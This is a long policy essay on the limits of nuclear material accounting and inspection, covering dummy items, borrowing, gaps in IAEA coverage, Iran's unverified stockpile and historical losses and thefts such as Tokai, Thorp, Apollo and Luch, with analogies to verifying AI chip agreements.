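Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that each fake gives the inspector an independent chance of detection. Fakes from one source are likely to resemble each other, so a check that passes one will probably pass them all. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector's method works on the kind of fake in the warehouse, the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, however many servers the inspector checks. The inspector should then spend money on a better check before paying for a bigger sample. The IAEA's glossary similarly cautions that the real chance of detection may be lower than its 20%, 50% and 90% levels, depending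 on how well the method recognises defects.

### Substitutes, moved labels, borrowed goods and false lists

The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes replacing missing items with dummies, such as dummy fuel assemblies. An inspector who only counts objects of the right shape would count these too, so inspectors should also test for whatever makes the real item valuable. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can check with a viewing device above the pool to tell fuel from other objects. Dummy servers feature in the allegations about diverted machines made by Super Micro, an American company. Switching a server on would be a first check. A fuller test would make it run a calculation that only the declared chips could finish in the time allowed.

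A working server may still be the wrong one if someone has moved a missing machine's label onto it. A number burned into the chip is harder to move than a sticker, but a number that a machine only reports over a cable is easy to copy. Cryptographic proof of identity is much stronger. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key on file. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. The random number changes every time, so a recording of an earlier answer won't work.

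The signature proves only that the key was used in the exchange, so the inspector must also confirm that the answer came from the machine in front of them. Keys can also leak. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, and therefore wants inspectors to examine the chip itself. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if its packaging is designed to show tampering.

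A working test or a signature doesn't help if the item is genuine but present only for the day of the inspection. The IAEA calls this borrowing. A plant replaces its missing material with material from another plant, and inspectors count the same material twice. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at the same time or by giving less warning. The standard notice for a routine inspection is at least 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but the model agreement allows the agency to make some visits without notice. The IAEA also uses random, short-notice inspections at fuel fabrication plants. The operator keeps filing up-to-date records in an electronic "mailbox", so its declarations are on file before the inspectors arrive.

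Serial numbers make borrowing harder, since a server from another warehouse has the wrong number. If inspectors also require a signature, the owner has to produce the original machine. A buyer who has resold it might still get it back for an inspection planned a month ahead. Shavit suggests that owners could send selected chips to a neutral inspection site instead of admitting inspectors to their data centres. This protects their secrets, but unless the deadline is short, it also gives them time to fetch a chip from somewhere else.

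None of these remedies works if the list of items is false. Inspectors choose their sample from a list of what should exist, and at a nuclear plant the operator prepares that list for the annual inventory check. If the operator leaves out 500 items, no one will ask to see them, and every item that inspectors do select may be genuine, in working order and in its proper place. Inspectors therefore need a list from someone else. The IAEA partly meets this need by matching the shipments that one plant or country reports with the receipts that another reports, and it sends governments the results twice a year. A plant that left a delivery off its books would then have to explain why the sender had a record of it.

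For AI chips, Shavit would start the list at the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Each holder would pass on responsibility along with the chips, and the most recent holder would have to answer for any that disappeared on the way. The final owner's name would go into a chip registry. The list would have gaps from the start, since manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate.

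*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the known ones. It suggests whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies as sources of evidence. These sources depend on people or outside information, and can reveal a building full of chips that inspectors would not have known to list.

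## Where do nuclear accounts have gaps?

Most of the world's bomb-usable material has never been on a list that nuclear inspectors could sample from, because it belongs to the armed forces of countries with nuclear weapons. The Center for Public Integrity (2018), an American investigative newsroom, cites an estimate that civil stocks make up 17% of the material governments hold. Even when material is listed, the accounts have sometimes been off by tens of kilograms for years.

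### Material that the IAEA does not count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and doesn't require them to accept inspections. Each has volunteered some civil facilities, and the IAEA inspects a selection of them. The governments can also withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the IAEA as concluding that material in the selected facilities either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow.

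This omission is deliberate, since the inspections exist to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but it is still a gap for anyone worried about theft. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return "if and when requested" as one of the agency's aims.

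Treaty members without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but the model agreement lets them withdraw material for military uses other than explosives, which in practice means naval reactor fuel. Inspectors would then be unable to track it for years. By 2025 no country had used this exemption, though Australia and Brazil both plan nuclear submarines and were discussing terms with the IAEA. Australia expects to receive sealed reactors that never need refuelling, and inspectors could account for each one much as they would a single item. Brazil intends to make its own fuel, which is harder to track because the uranium passes through several processes first.

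Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the usual safeguards regime to reduce their workload, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains. A country can qualify with as much as 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Under the original text, a government doesn't have to report an opening inventory and inspectors make no routine visits, so nobody outside can confirm that the country is below the limit. The IAEA's board tightened the text in 2005. By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 86 countries had the revised version and 13 still had the original, while three treaty members had no safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about countries with the original version. Most of them probably have nothing worth diverting, but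 inspectors haven't verified this.

Nuclear accounts also omit material that a government never declared. The ordinary agreement covers this material in law, but inspectors mostly visit places that governments have declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency considers that it can vouch for the absence of undeclared material only where both agreements are in force.

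### American exports and loans

Governments also lose track of material they export. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, says the United States exported about 17,500 kg of highly enriched uranium under agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. In 1992 Congress told the responsible agencies to find out where it was, and a year later they had verified the location of 1,160 kg, or 7%.

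Officials believed they knew where most of the 16 tonnes was, with over 10,000 kg in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan and another 2,000 kg mainly elsewhere in Europe. But they were relying on old export records, which must be checked against partners' own inventories to complete a reconciliation. The United States had 27 cooperation agreements, which generally require the partner to report its inventory on request. It compared records every year with just five partners and had not systematically asked the others for their inventories.

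The GAO wanted yearly reconciliations with every partner. The Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear plants, replied that these were unnecessary. They were partly right, because much of the material is in countries where international inspectors already check the holder's accounts. Still, the reconciliations would have cost little, and the agencies could not answer Congress without them.

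In 2015 the GAO found that the Energy Department had never made an authoritative inventory of the plutonium it had lent to other countries. For 20 years, American inspectors had not visited 11 foreign sites that held US-made bomb-grade uranium. In June 2018 a spokesman told the Center for Public Integrity that the department was still working on the inventory, but gave no date for finishing it.

Loans inside the United States were no better documented. In 2009 the Energy Department's inspector general reported on material that the department had lent from military stocks to researchers, companies and other agencies. Until 2004 the official records listed at least a pound of plutonium (0.45 kg) and 45 pounds of highly enriched uranium (20 kg) as securely stored when they were missing. The inspector general added that the department might still be unable to detect lost or stolen material, and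 that it had not corrected dozens of faults identified eight years earlier.

The Center for Public Integrity calls the 20 kg of highly enriched uranium enough for at least five bombs, but that figure assumes nine pounds per bomb and therefore a very skilled designer. By the IAEA's standard, the amount is less than one significant quantity. The record-keeping seems more alarming than the amount, because nobody had compared the lender's register with what the borrowers held, which is about the simplest reconciliation there is. When an Idaho State University employee counted the university's small plutonium sources in October 2017, there were 13 instead of 14. The university had borrowed the missing source, which weighed about a gram, in 1991.

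### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran is the most serious current case of an account that nobody can check. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in nine days later, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and reaching that from 60% takes little further enrichment. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

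Those decimal places overstate how much is known. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' operating records. The total is a book inventory for a single day, and there has been no physical inventory since then to compare it with. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) notes. By November 2026, Iran's material had gone unchecked for 17 months.

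Between the two rounds of attacks, Iran let inspectors into nearly all of its undamaged facilities at least once. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA relies on commercial satellite images for all other sites. The images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, which the IAEA has never inspected and cannot precisely locate. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

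In a further report on 13 November 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the location of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is also unknown. These reports do not establish that Iran diverted anything, and Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

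Iran says it cannot be obliged to accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover, and military action did follow IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The complaint has some basis, because a record of exactly where a country keeps its uranium could help an attacker as well as an inspector. But the agreement has no clause that lets Iran suspend it, and a government that had moved its uranium to a secret plant would make the same argument.

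The account may not close even if inspectors return. Iran stored the uranium as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders, which inspectors can count and weigh if they are intact. If some have burst or lie under rubble, inspectors would have to make bulk measurements in a bombed tunnel. Suppose they find 400 of the 441 kg of 60% material. The missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. Iran could attribute the shortfall to the bombing, and might well be right, but nobody could confirm this without extensive excavation.

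Inspectors would also have to look for places where Iran could enrich the missing uranium further. They have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since February 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

### Plutonium stuck in the equipment

Inspectors had access to the plants in the next few cases, and the accounts still didn't balance.

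A plant at Tokai in Japan began mixing plutonium and uranium powders into reactor fuel in 1988. Workers handled the powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. The operator, PNC, soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to surfaces and collecting in cracks and corners. Nuclear accountants call this material holdup. PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built an instrument to measure the holdup without opening the boxes, but its biases left an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

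By 1994 the inventory difference had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, and 15% of that is about 10 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the boxes open, but PNC resisted. The dispute lasted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the difference public that year. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that the difference was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity. Kuperman and colleagues contrast the two years this took with the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss within a month.

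The innocent explanation seems to have been right for most of the 69 kg. But PNC had to take the equipment apart to show this, and it did so only after the publicity.

The same site had between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in scrap from decades of fuel work. The best instrument's measurements of heavily contaminated scrap were uncertain by 10 to 50%. Even at 10%, the uncertainty on 150 kg is 15 kg, and multiplying by 3.29 gives a detection threshold of 49 kg, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the operator agreed to spend five years making the scrap uniform enough to sample properly. Lyman could find no public information about the outcome.

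Holdup can also hide a surplus. When a fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. Two weeks into the clean-up in 2009, workers had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. The plutonium was still in the building, but the operator had not known about as much as 31 kg of it, and an insider could have taken part of that without causing a shortage in the accounts.

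### The shortfall at Tokai's reprocessing plant

Tokai also has a reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the incoming spent fuel supposedly contained. This was 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of the total. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste and 12 kg to the chopped fuel tubes, and calculated that 29 kg had decayed into another element, americium, which left 59 kg unexplained.

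Kuperman and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because waste is hard to measure and the make-up of the original fuel is uncertain. But the shipper's figure was only a calculation, so some of the "missing" plutonium may never have existed.

Whether a remainder of 59 kg is worrying depends on how the measurement errors added up over the years. The plant had handled roughly 7,000 kg, so the remainder is a little under 1%. If the measurements had the same 1% bias every year, sigma for the whole period would be about 70 kg, and a shortfall of 59 kg would be unremarkable. If the errors were independent from year to year, sigma would be about 14 kg, and the shortfall would be more than four times that. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. A full reckoning every few years, while the waste from each period was still easy to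 identify, would have made the shortfall much easier to assess.

### The leak at Thorp

In February 2005, an audit of Sellafield, the British site that includes the Thorp reprocessing plant, found a 29.6 kg discrepancy in the plutonium accounts. The operator, BNFL, replied that nothing had left without authorisation and that Thorp's statistical controls were the most advanced in the world. At the time, dissolved fuel was leaking from a broken pipe inside the plant. By the time staff found the leak in April, 83.4 cubic metres had escaped, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (24 significant quantities).

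The pipe fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, so the liquid escaped before anyone had measured it, and the loss appeared as a shipper-receiver difference. The safeguards department noticed an anomaly in March, about eight months after the leak began, and staff needed another month to find the cause. The accountants still detected the problem before the safety instruments did, several of which were out of order. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, had access to the operator's accounts and process data but raised no alarm.

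The loss at Thorp was fully explained, because the liquid had collected in a sealed cell below the pipe and staff could pump it out. That makes Thorp the most useful of these cases for testing material accounting. Nobody was trying to hide the loss, and it was far bigger than a thief would need, yet it went unnoticed for most of a year. BNFL said afterwards that its accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time.

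### Six tons of American military material

The largest published inventory difference is in the US weapons programme, at roughly six US tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium according to a 2012 count. The Energy Department's histories give about 2.4 tonnes for plutonium and 3.2 tonnes for highly enriched uranium, which is around 2% of the plutonium the country made or acquired and 0.3% of the uranium. Those percentages look ordinary, but the quantities would be enough for hundreds of bombs.

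This loss built up gradually from the 1940s in factories that were working as fast as they could, and the government added up the differences only decades later. The Center for Public Integrity reports that officials presume most of the material stuck in pipes, filters and machines or went missing through paperwork errors. This remains a presumption because many of those factories no longer exist. Charles Ferguson, a physicist at the US National Academies of Sciences, says that for nearly 40 years officials had no effective way of knowing whether significant quantities of bomb-grade uranium were being diverted.

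The United States has published its inventory difference, but Russia has not tried to calculate its own. American officials who have studied Russia's production say that factories there routinely adjusted their logbooks to match the official quotas.

### Why the innocent explanation usually wins

In the two Tokai cases and the American one, the decisive measurement came years after the material went missing from the accounts, or never came. It came sooner at Thorp, but was still slow. Delay matters because evidence is lost as the plutonium decays, scrap gets mixed, waste goes into storage with other waste, and the people who ran the process retire.

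All the plants also had an innocent explanation before anyone had checked it. Plutonium does stick to gloveboxes, and pipes do leak. Because such explanations are usually correct and cutting open a glovebox to check is expensive, a manager has reason to accept one without looking, and a careful thief would rely on that. An explanation should be believed once somebody has recovered the material or measured it where it is supposed to be. The explanation for Thorp meets that standard and the one for Tokai's fuel plant mostly does, but much of the American difference is still only presumed to be innocent.

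### The missing uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania

In one case, suspicion of diversion has never gone away. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) opened a plant in Apollo in 1957 to process highly enriched uranium, much of it for the US government. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both supplied the uranium and regulated the plant, took a thorough inventory. After allowing for known process losses, it could not account for about 93 kg. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium, and the commission said it had no evidence of diversion.

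Suspicion fell on Israel, which was building its first bombs around then. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had close business ties with the Israeli government. In September 1968 four Israelis visited the plant, including Rafi Eitan, a senior intelligence officer. A CIA official, Carl Duckett, told the NRC in 1976 that the CIA believed uranium from Apollo had gone into Israeli weapons. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, and Roger Mattson, a former NRC official, set out the case for diversion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2010. Their strongest evidence is that the CIA reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium near Israel's Dimona reactor that matched the type supplied to NUMEC. The plant's losses also fell after Shapiro's company sold it. The Energy Department puts them at 269 kg up to 1968 and 76 kg in the following decade.

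Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged anyone. In *The Samson Option* (1991), a book about Israel's nuclear weapons that was otherwise critical of its government, Seymour Hersh argued that the missing uranium had been lost in processing. About 90 kg more went missing in the mid-1970s, after another company had taken over the plant. NRC investigators traced over half of it to losses that nobody had previously counted, including uranium in workers' clothes, air-cleaning equipment and the floor. Workers dismantling the plant later recovered roughly 100 kg of uranium.

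That recovery does not settle whether uranium was diverted, even though the amount is so close to the 93 kg, because the plant ran for more than a decade after the 1965 inventory and the later owners left uranium in the building too. The lower losses after 1968 do not prove a theft, since new owners may have run a cleaner process or handled less material. The accounts are consistent with either diversion or ordinary losses. The traces from Dimona could distinguish between the two, and on balance they make diversion look somewhat more likely than not, but the CIA has never published the measurements.

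The GAO reviewed the affair in 1978 and reached no verdict, but it concluded that a prompt, joint effort by the Atomic Energy Commission, the FBI and the CIA might have solved the case. The FBI did not begin a full investigation of the possible diversion until 1976, 11 years after the inventory.

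## Why do thefts and losses so often go unreported?

At Apollo the accounts had a shortage, but investigators never established a theft. In the known thefts of bomb-usable material, by contrast, police usually found material that its owner had not reported missing. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard University, writes in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* (2009) that in virtually all the known cases nobody had noticed the material was gone until it was seized. He cites 18 cases of theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that governments had confirmed to the IAEA. Insiders appear to have committed every documented theft but one, and in that one an insider helped an outsider.

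The figure of 18 is too high because, as Bunn notes in *Beyond Crises*, three of the cases were accidents, such as a package that someone in New Jersey threw away by mistake, and five others involved less than a gram. It is also too low. The Russian government never confirmed at least three well-documented Russian thefts from 1992 and 1993 to the IAEA, so the list omits them. The agency stopped publishing updates to the list after 2008.

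The IAEA publishes totals from its Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 governments report voluntarily. Most of the missing or stolen material in the database comes from industrial and medical equipment and is no use for a bomb. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. There were 730 thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55% of them during transport. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the material has not been recovered in more than 59% of the transport cases. Transport may be especially risky, but it may also be overrepresented in the data because a stolen van is harder to overlook than a few missing grams in a laboratory.

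The number of reported incidents depends partly on how willing governments are to report. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), only 34 of the 145 governments reported anything in 2025. The number of incidents rose from 147 to 236 that year because governments reported some retrospectively. An earlier jump, in 2006 and 2007, came from one government changing its reporting practice.

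### Three seizures from one source

In May 1999 a Bulgarian border guard at Ruse found 10 grams of highly enriched uranium inside an air compressor in the boot of a car. French police found half a gram in a van in Paris in July 2001, and Moldovan police seized about 4 grams in Chisinau in June 2011. The sellers said they had much more, 30 kg in the Paris case and 10 kg in Chisinau. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the containers were identical and that American and French scientists matched the uranium to a single stockpile. American officials believe it came from Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, which produced the Bulgarian sample in about October 1993, but Russia has never acknowledged a loss.

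American intelligence officials take the possibility of the larger stock seriously, but nobody has proved it exists. The Bulgarian ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep reference samples from each production run, and Bunn told the Center that a thief could sweep hundreds of these into a suitcase. A few hundred 10-gram ampoules would total only a few kilograms. But each is a separate item, so someone counting the shelf should have noticed they were missing.

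The seizures don't show why Mayak's managers reported no loss. They may never have detected one, they may have noticed one and put it down to something harmless, or they may have recognised a theft and not reported it. Better measurements would help only in the first case.

### A theft inside the loss allowance

The best-documented undetected theft took place in 1992 at Luch, a research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. The thief, a chemical engineer named Leonid Smirnov, described it in a 1996 Frontline interview titled *Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong. His salary had collapsed in value after the 1992 economic reforms. He read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium and decided to do the same.

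From May to September, while his colleagues were out smoking, he repeatedly filled a small vial with about 60 grams of uranium enriched to 90%, wiped it clean and put it in his pocket. There were no detectors at the exits. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony. He stopped when he thought he had stolen as much as the thieves in the article. Investigators later found that he had 1,538 grams.

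Smirnov weighed the uranium and kept the accounts for it himself. The plant allowed about 3% for "irretrievable losses" such as spills and residues. By working neatly he could lose less than that, and he took about 1% a month. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* also puts the theft at 1% of the facility's material. If so, the total was about 154 kg and the 3% allowance was about 4.6 kg, three times what he took.

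This differs from hiding a theft in measurement error, because the 3% was a limit on how much staff were allowed to lose, not an estimate of how much they had lost. Suppose 3% normally went into the waste, and once Smirnov started stealing, 2% went into the waste and 1% went home with him. The recorded loss would have stayed the same, so even Page's test, which detects changes in the pattern of differences, would not have raised an alarm. Measuring the waste would have revealed the theft, because it would have contained a third less uranium than the books implied, but only if someone other than Smirnov did the measuring.

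Camp recommends tighter loss limits, radiation monitors and a rule that nobody works with the material alone. The rule against working alone seems the most useful. Smirnov could have adapted to a tighter limit by taking less each time, and monitors may miss highly enriched uranium because it is only weakly radioactive and easy to shield. A colleague in the room would have made filling the vials much harder.

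The police caught Smirnov by chance in October. He said he met some neighbours while waiting for a train to Moscow, and the police arrested the whole group because the neighbours had stolen batteries from their factory. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says instead that the police suspected Smirnov of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either version. According to PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, nobody at the plant had noticed the loss before his arrest, so it appears that Luch failed to detect the theft, not that managers kept quiet about it.

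A theft from a fuel plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, took even longer to emerge. A machinist told police he had carried about 3 kg of weapons-grade uranium out of the front gate in a pair of protective gloves. A relative, a butcher in St Petersburg, kept it in a jar in his refrigerator while looking for a buyer. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* quotes a prosecutor who dated the theft to the spring of 1992, two years before the attempted sale. The Tobin Project's *Make America Safe Preventing Nuclear 9 11* points out that the Soviet accounting system was poorly suited to detecting theft because its purpose was to monitor production.

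### Shortages that somebody explains away

Sometimes the accounts reveal a shortage, and the people responsible for the material decide it is harmless. It is natural to ask them because they know the process best, but they also have the most to lose if the material was stolen. They may offer an innocent explanation before investigating, as BNFL did at Thorp.

Bunn reports that a large amount of highly enriched uranium was unaccounted for in the 1960s at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, and that the plant's inventory differences continued to exceed the permitted statistical limits for decades afterwards. An occasional excess can be chance, but a plant that keeps exceeding the limit is either losing material or measuring less accurately than it claims. There is no proof of theft at Erwin. But if a plant can exceed its limit for decades and keep operating, staff will come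 to expect excesses, and one caused by a real theft would look like the others.

The conflict of interest is worst when the suspects run the plant. Bunn thinks the balance of evidence from Apollo suggests that senior managers took the uranium and gave it to Israel. If so, the company's explanations for the shortage came from the thieves or from people who worked for them.

It may also be cheaper for a company to pay for missing material, as NUMEC did, than to stop production and search for it. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission imposed no security rules on private companies that held bomb-usable material, because it assumed they would look after something so valuable. But a company loses only the price of the uranium, which is far less than the harm from a bomb that could destroy a city.

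### Losses that the holder knows about

In March 2017 two specialists from the Idaho National Laboratory drove to San Antonio, Texas, to collect nuclear material from a research laboratory. They brought radiation detectors and, to calibrate them, a small disk of plutonium and a caesium source. They left all of it in cases overnight on the back seat of a rented car outside their hotel. By morning someone had smashed the window and taken the cases. The Center for Public Integrity's *Plutonium is missing, but the government says nothing* (2018) revealed the theft 16 months later, when officials still did not know where either source was.

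The specialists knew the next morning what was missing, so accounting didn't fail here. The laboratory told the police and the Energy Department, and the police telephoned the FBI, but none of them told the public. The Center found a brief mention in an internal Energy Department report and later got the police file through a freedom of information request.

The laboratory said the plutonium was not enough for a bomb and that the sources posed little or no danger, but would not say how much there was. The police closed the case to avoid "chasing a ghost" after one of the specialists told them that the amount was unimportant. A better argument for silence is that someone who breaks into a car may not realise that the cases contain plutonium, and an announcement would reveal it. But this justifies a delay of a few weeks more easily than one of 16 months.

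The laboratory also reported on its own conduct, describing the car park as a secure spot with high walls on two sides and patrolling guards. But police recorded 87 thefts at the hotel and its car park in 2016 and 2017. A month after the theft, colleagues gave one of the specialists an award. Later that year, the Energy Department gave the laboratory's contractor an "A" grade, 97% of its available bonus and a five-year extension.

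At Idaho State University, by contrast, the employee who found a plutonium source missing told the radiation safety officer, who told the NRC. The NRC fined the university $8,500 for mishandling the plutonium and reporting the loss years late. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since the contractor's bonus was for running an entire laboratory. Still, a manager who knew about both would be unlikely to conclude that reporting a loss is to their advantage.

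The largest NRC fine in the 18 months before the article was only $22,500, so embarrassment and extra scrutiny probably do more than fines to deter managers from reporting. Unclear duties also make it easier to say nothing. In San Antonio the laboratory, the department, the police and the FBI all knew about the theft, and each could leave the announcement to the others. After the article appeared, a Texas congressman asked the energy secretary why nobody had informed the public.

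Governments have similar reasons for silence, and they can also classify the evidence. In the 1990s, Russian officials denied that uranium seized abroad was theirs. The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up* reports their complaint that German and Czech authorities had not sent the analyses Russia requested. American scientists later gave a Russian institute half a gram of the uranium seized in Bulgaria and paid it $50,000 to do its own analysis. The institute confirmed the earlier measurements but said that any country with the right facilities could have made the uranium.

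In November 2002, however, Yuri Vishnevskiy, a senior Russian nuclear safety official, said that small quantities of nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, had disappeared from Russian facilities. So someone knew about at least some of the losses on which the government stayed silent. The ODNI's *Annual Report to Congress on the Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear* (2011), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, notes that Russia typically does not reveal the results of its investigations.

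### What the seizures cannot show

Nearly every seizure involved an unnoticed theft, but this does not show that accounting misses nearly every theft. Suppose insiders attempt 100 thefts, and plants detect 80 of them through their accounts within days and quietly recover the material. The other 20 go unnoticed, and the police seize the material from ten of them. All ten seizures then involve unnoticed thefts, even though accounting detected 80% of thefts. The list of seizures would look the same if accounting had detected none of the 100 thefts and the police had seized material from ten.

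Some thefts fail early. In 1998, Russian security services reported catching workers at a nuclear facility in the Chelyabinsk region who were trying to divert 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. That is almost as much as all publicly known seizures from 1992 to 2015, which Stanev and Fetter's *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* puts at 19.72 kg. But the security services got the credit, not the plant's accountants. If accounting often caught thieves, at least a few cases would probably have become public, so their absence is weak evidence that it doesn't.

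Seizures also can't show how much material is still missing unless one knows what share the police recover. If they have seized 20 kg, another 180 kg is still missing at a recovery rate of 10%, but only 30 kg at a rate of 40%. Stanev and Fetter borrow recovery rates from other black markets: 6 to 16% for heroin in the United States, 24 to 43% for cocaine, 4 to 19% for African ivory and 6 to 20% for stolen art. At rates like these, there is an even chance that less than 65 to 95 kg is missing, and a 90% chance that it is less than 180 to 320 kg.

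Nobody knows whether uranium thieves resemble cocaine smugglers. Drug traffickers have regular customers and decades of practice, while Smirnov planned to find a buyer by dropping hints at company offices in Moscow. His inexperience made him easier to catch. Someone who stole uranium for a waiting buyer would not need to advertise, and the material might never be seized.

Stanev and Fetter also try a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, in which catching the same animals repeatedly suggests that there aren't many others. Here a "recapture" is a second seizure from the same source. Counting one recapture among 21 seizures, they estimate that about 105 batches were in circulation, with a standard deviation of about 70. This estimate isn't worth much, because it depends so heavily on one forensic match that without it the formula gives an infinite number.

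Their overall best estimate is 80 kg, or 180 kg after allowing for large batches that nobody has seized. They call their assumptions highly questionable, and the estimates are best read as showing that several bombs' worth of missing material would be consistent with the seizures. The estimates don't give the share of thefts that accounting misses. American intelligence agencies claim only, in the ODNI report, that undetected smuggling has occurred and that they do not know the total. Repeated seizures in Georgia and Moldova make it hard to dispute that some smuggling has gone undetected.

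### Getting people to report

A fixed deadline prevents holders from delaying a report because they are still investigating. Civil holders in the United States must report to the NRC, which creates a public record. The regulator counted eight missing items in 2017, two of which had not been recovered. The Energy Department publishes no such tally for military material. But if the deadline runs from the day a holder discovers the loss, holders who rarely count their material can go longer without having to report. Idaho State University borrowed its source in 1991, and by the 2017 count nobody could say when it had disappeared. The deadline should therefore be paired with a schedule for counting, so that a missed count is itself an offence.

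Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, makes the related proposal that the national authority set the smallest theft a plant must be able to detect and the longest it may take to detect it. At Luch, such a standard would have shown that the 3% allowance was far too generous before anyone exploited it.

People who report losses also need protection, and nuclear safety offers a partial precedent. American reactor operators report safety incidents to an industry body, which analyses them, sends the lessons to every operator, and organises reviews of whether operators have acted on them. Bunn would like a shared database for security incidents too. The safety system suggests that companies will report their own mistakes if everyone else has to. It is less clear that this would work for thefts, because a report may accuse a colleague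 and its details may help the next thief. Smirnov got the idea for his theft, and the weight to aim for, from a newspaper. Reporting confidentially to a regulator, with a public notice later, would reduce that risk.

There is more historical evidence for independent investigation. Bunn describes how American nuclear security improved mainly after scandals, attacks or outside reviews, while operators opposed nearly every new rule, including one that required a couple of armed guards on shipments of bomb material. In the early 1970s congressional auditors published a photograph of 48 kg of highly enriched uranium unguarded on a trolley at an airport. In 1985 a special team reviewed the Energy Department's sites and made 94 recommendations, which the department spent an estimated $1.5 billion carrying out. Those reviews dealt mostly with guards and fences. For material accounting, Kikuchi suggests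 that Japan's national inspectors, who already compare operators' declarations with the material in the plants, also cover insider theft.

Besides access, an investigator needs the power to stop production and order a measurement. Inspectors at Tokai's fuel plant had access but could not make the operator open its gloveboxes.

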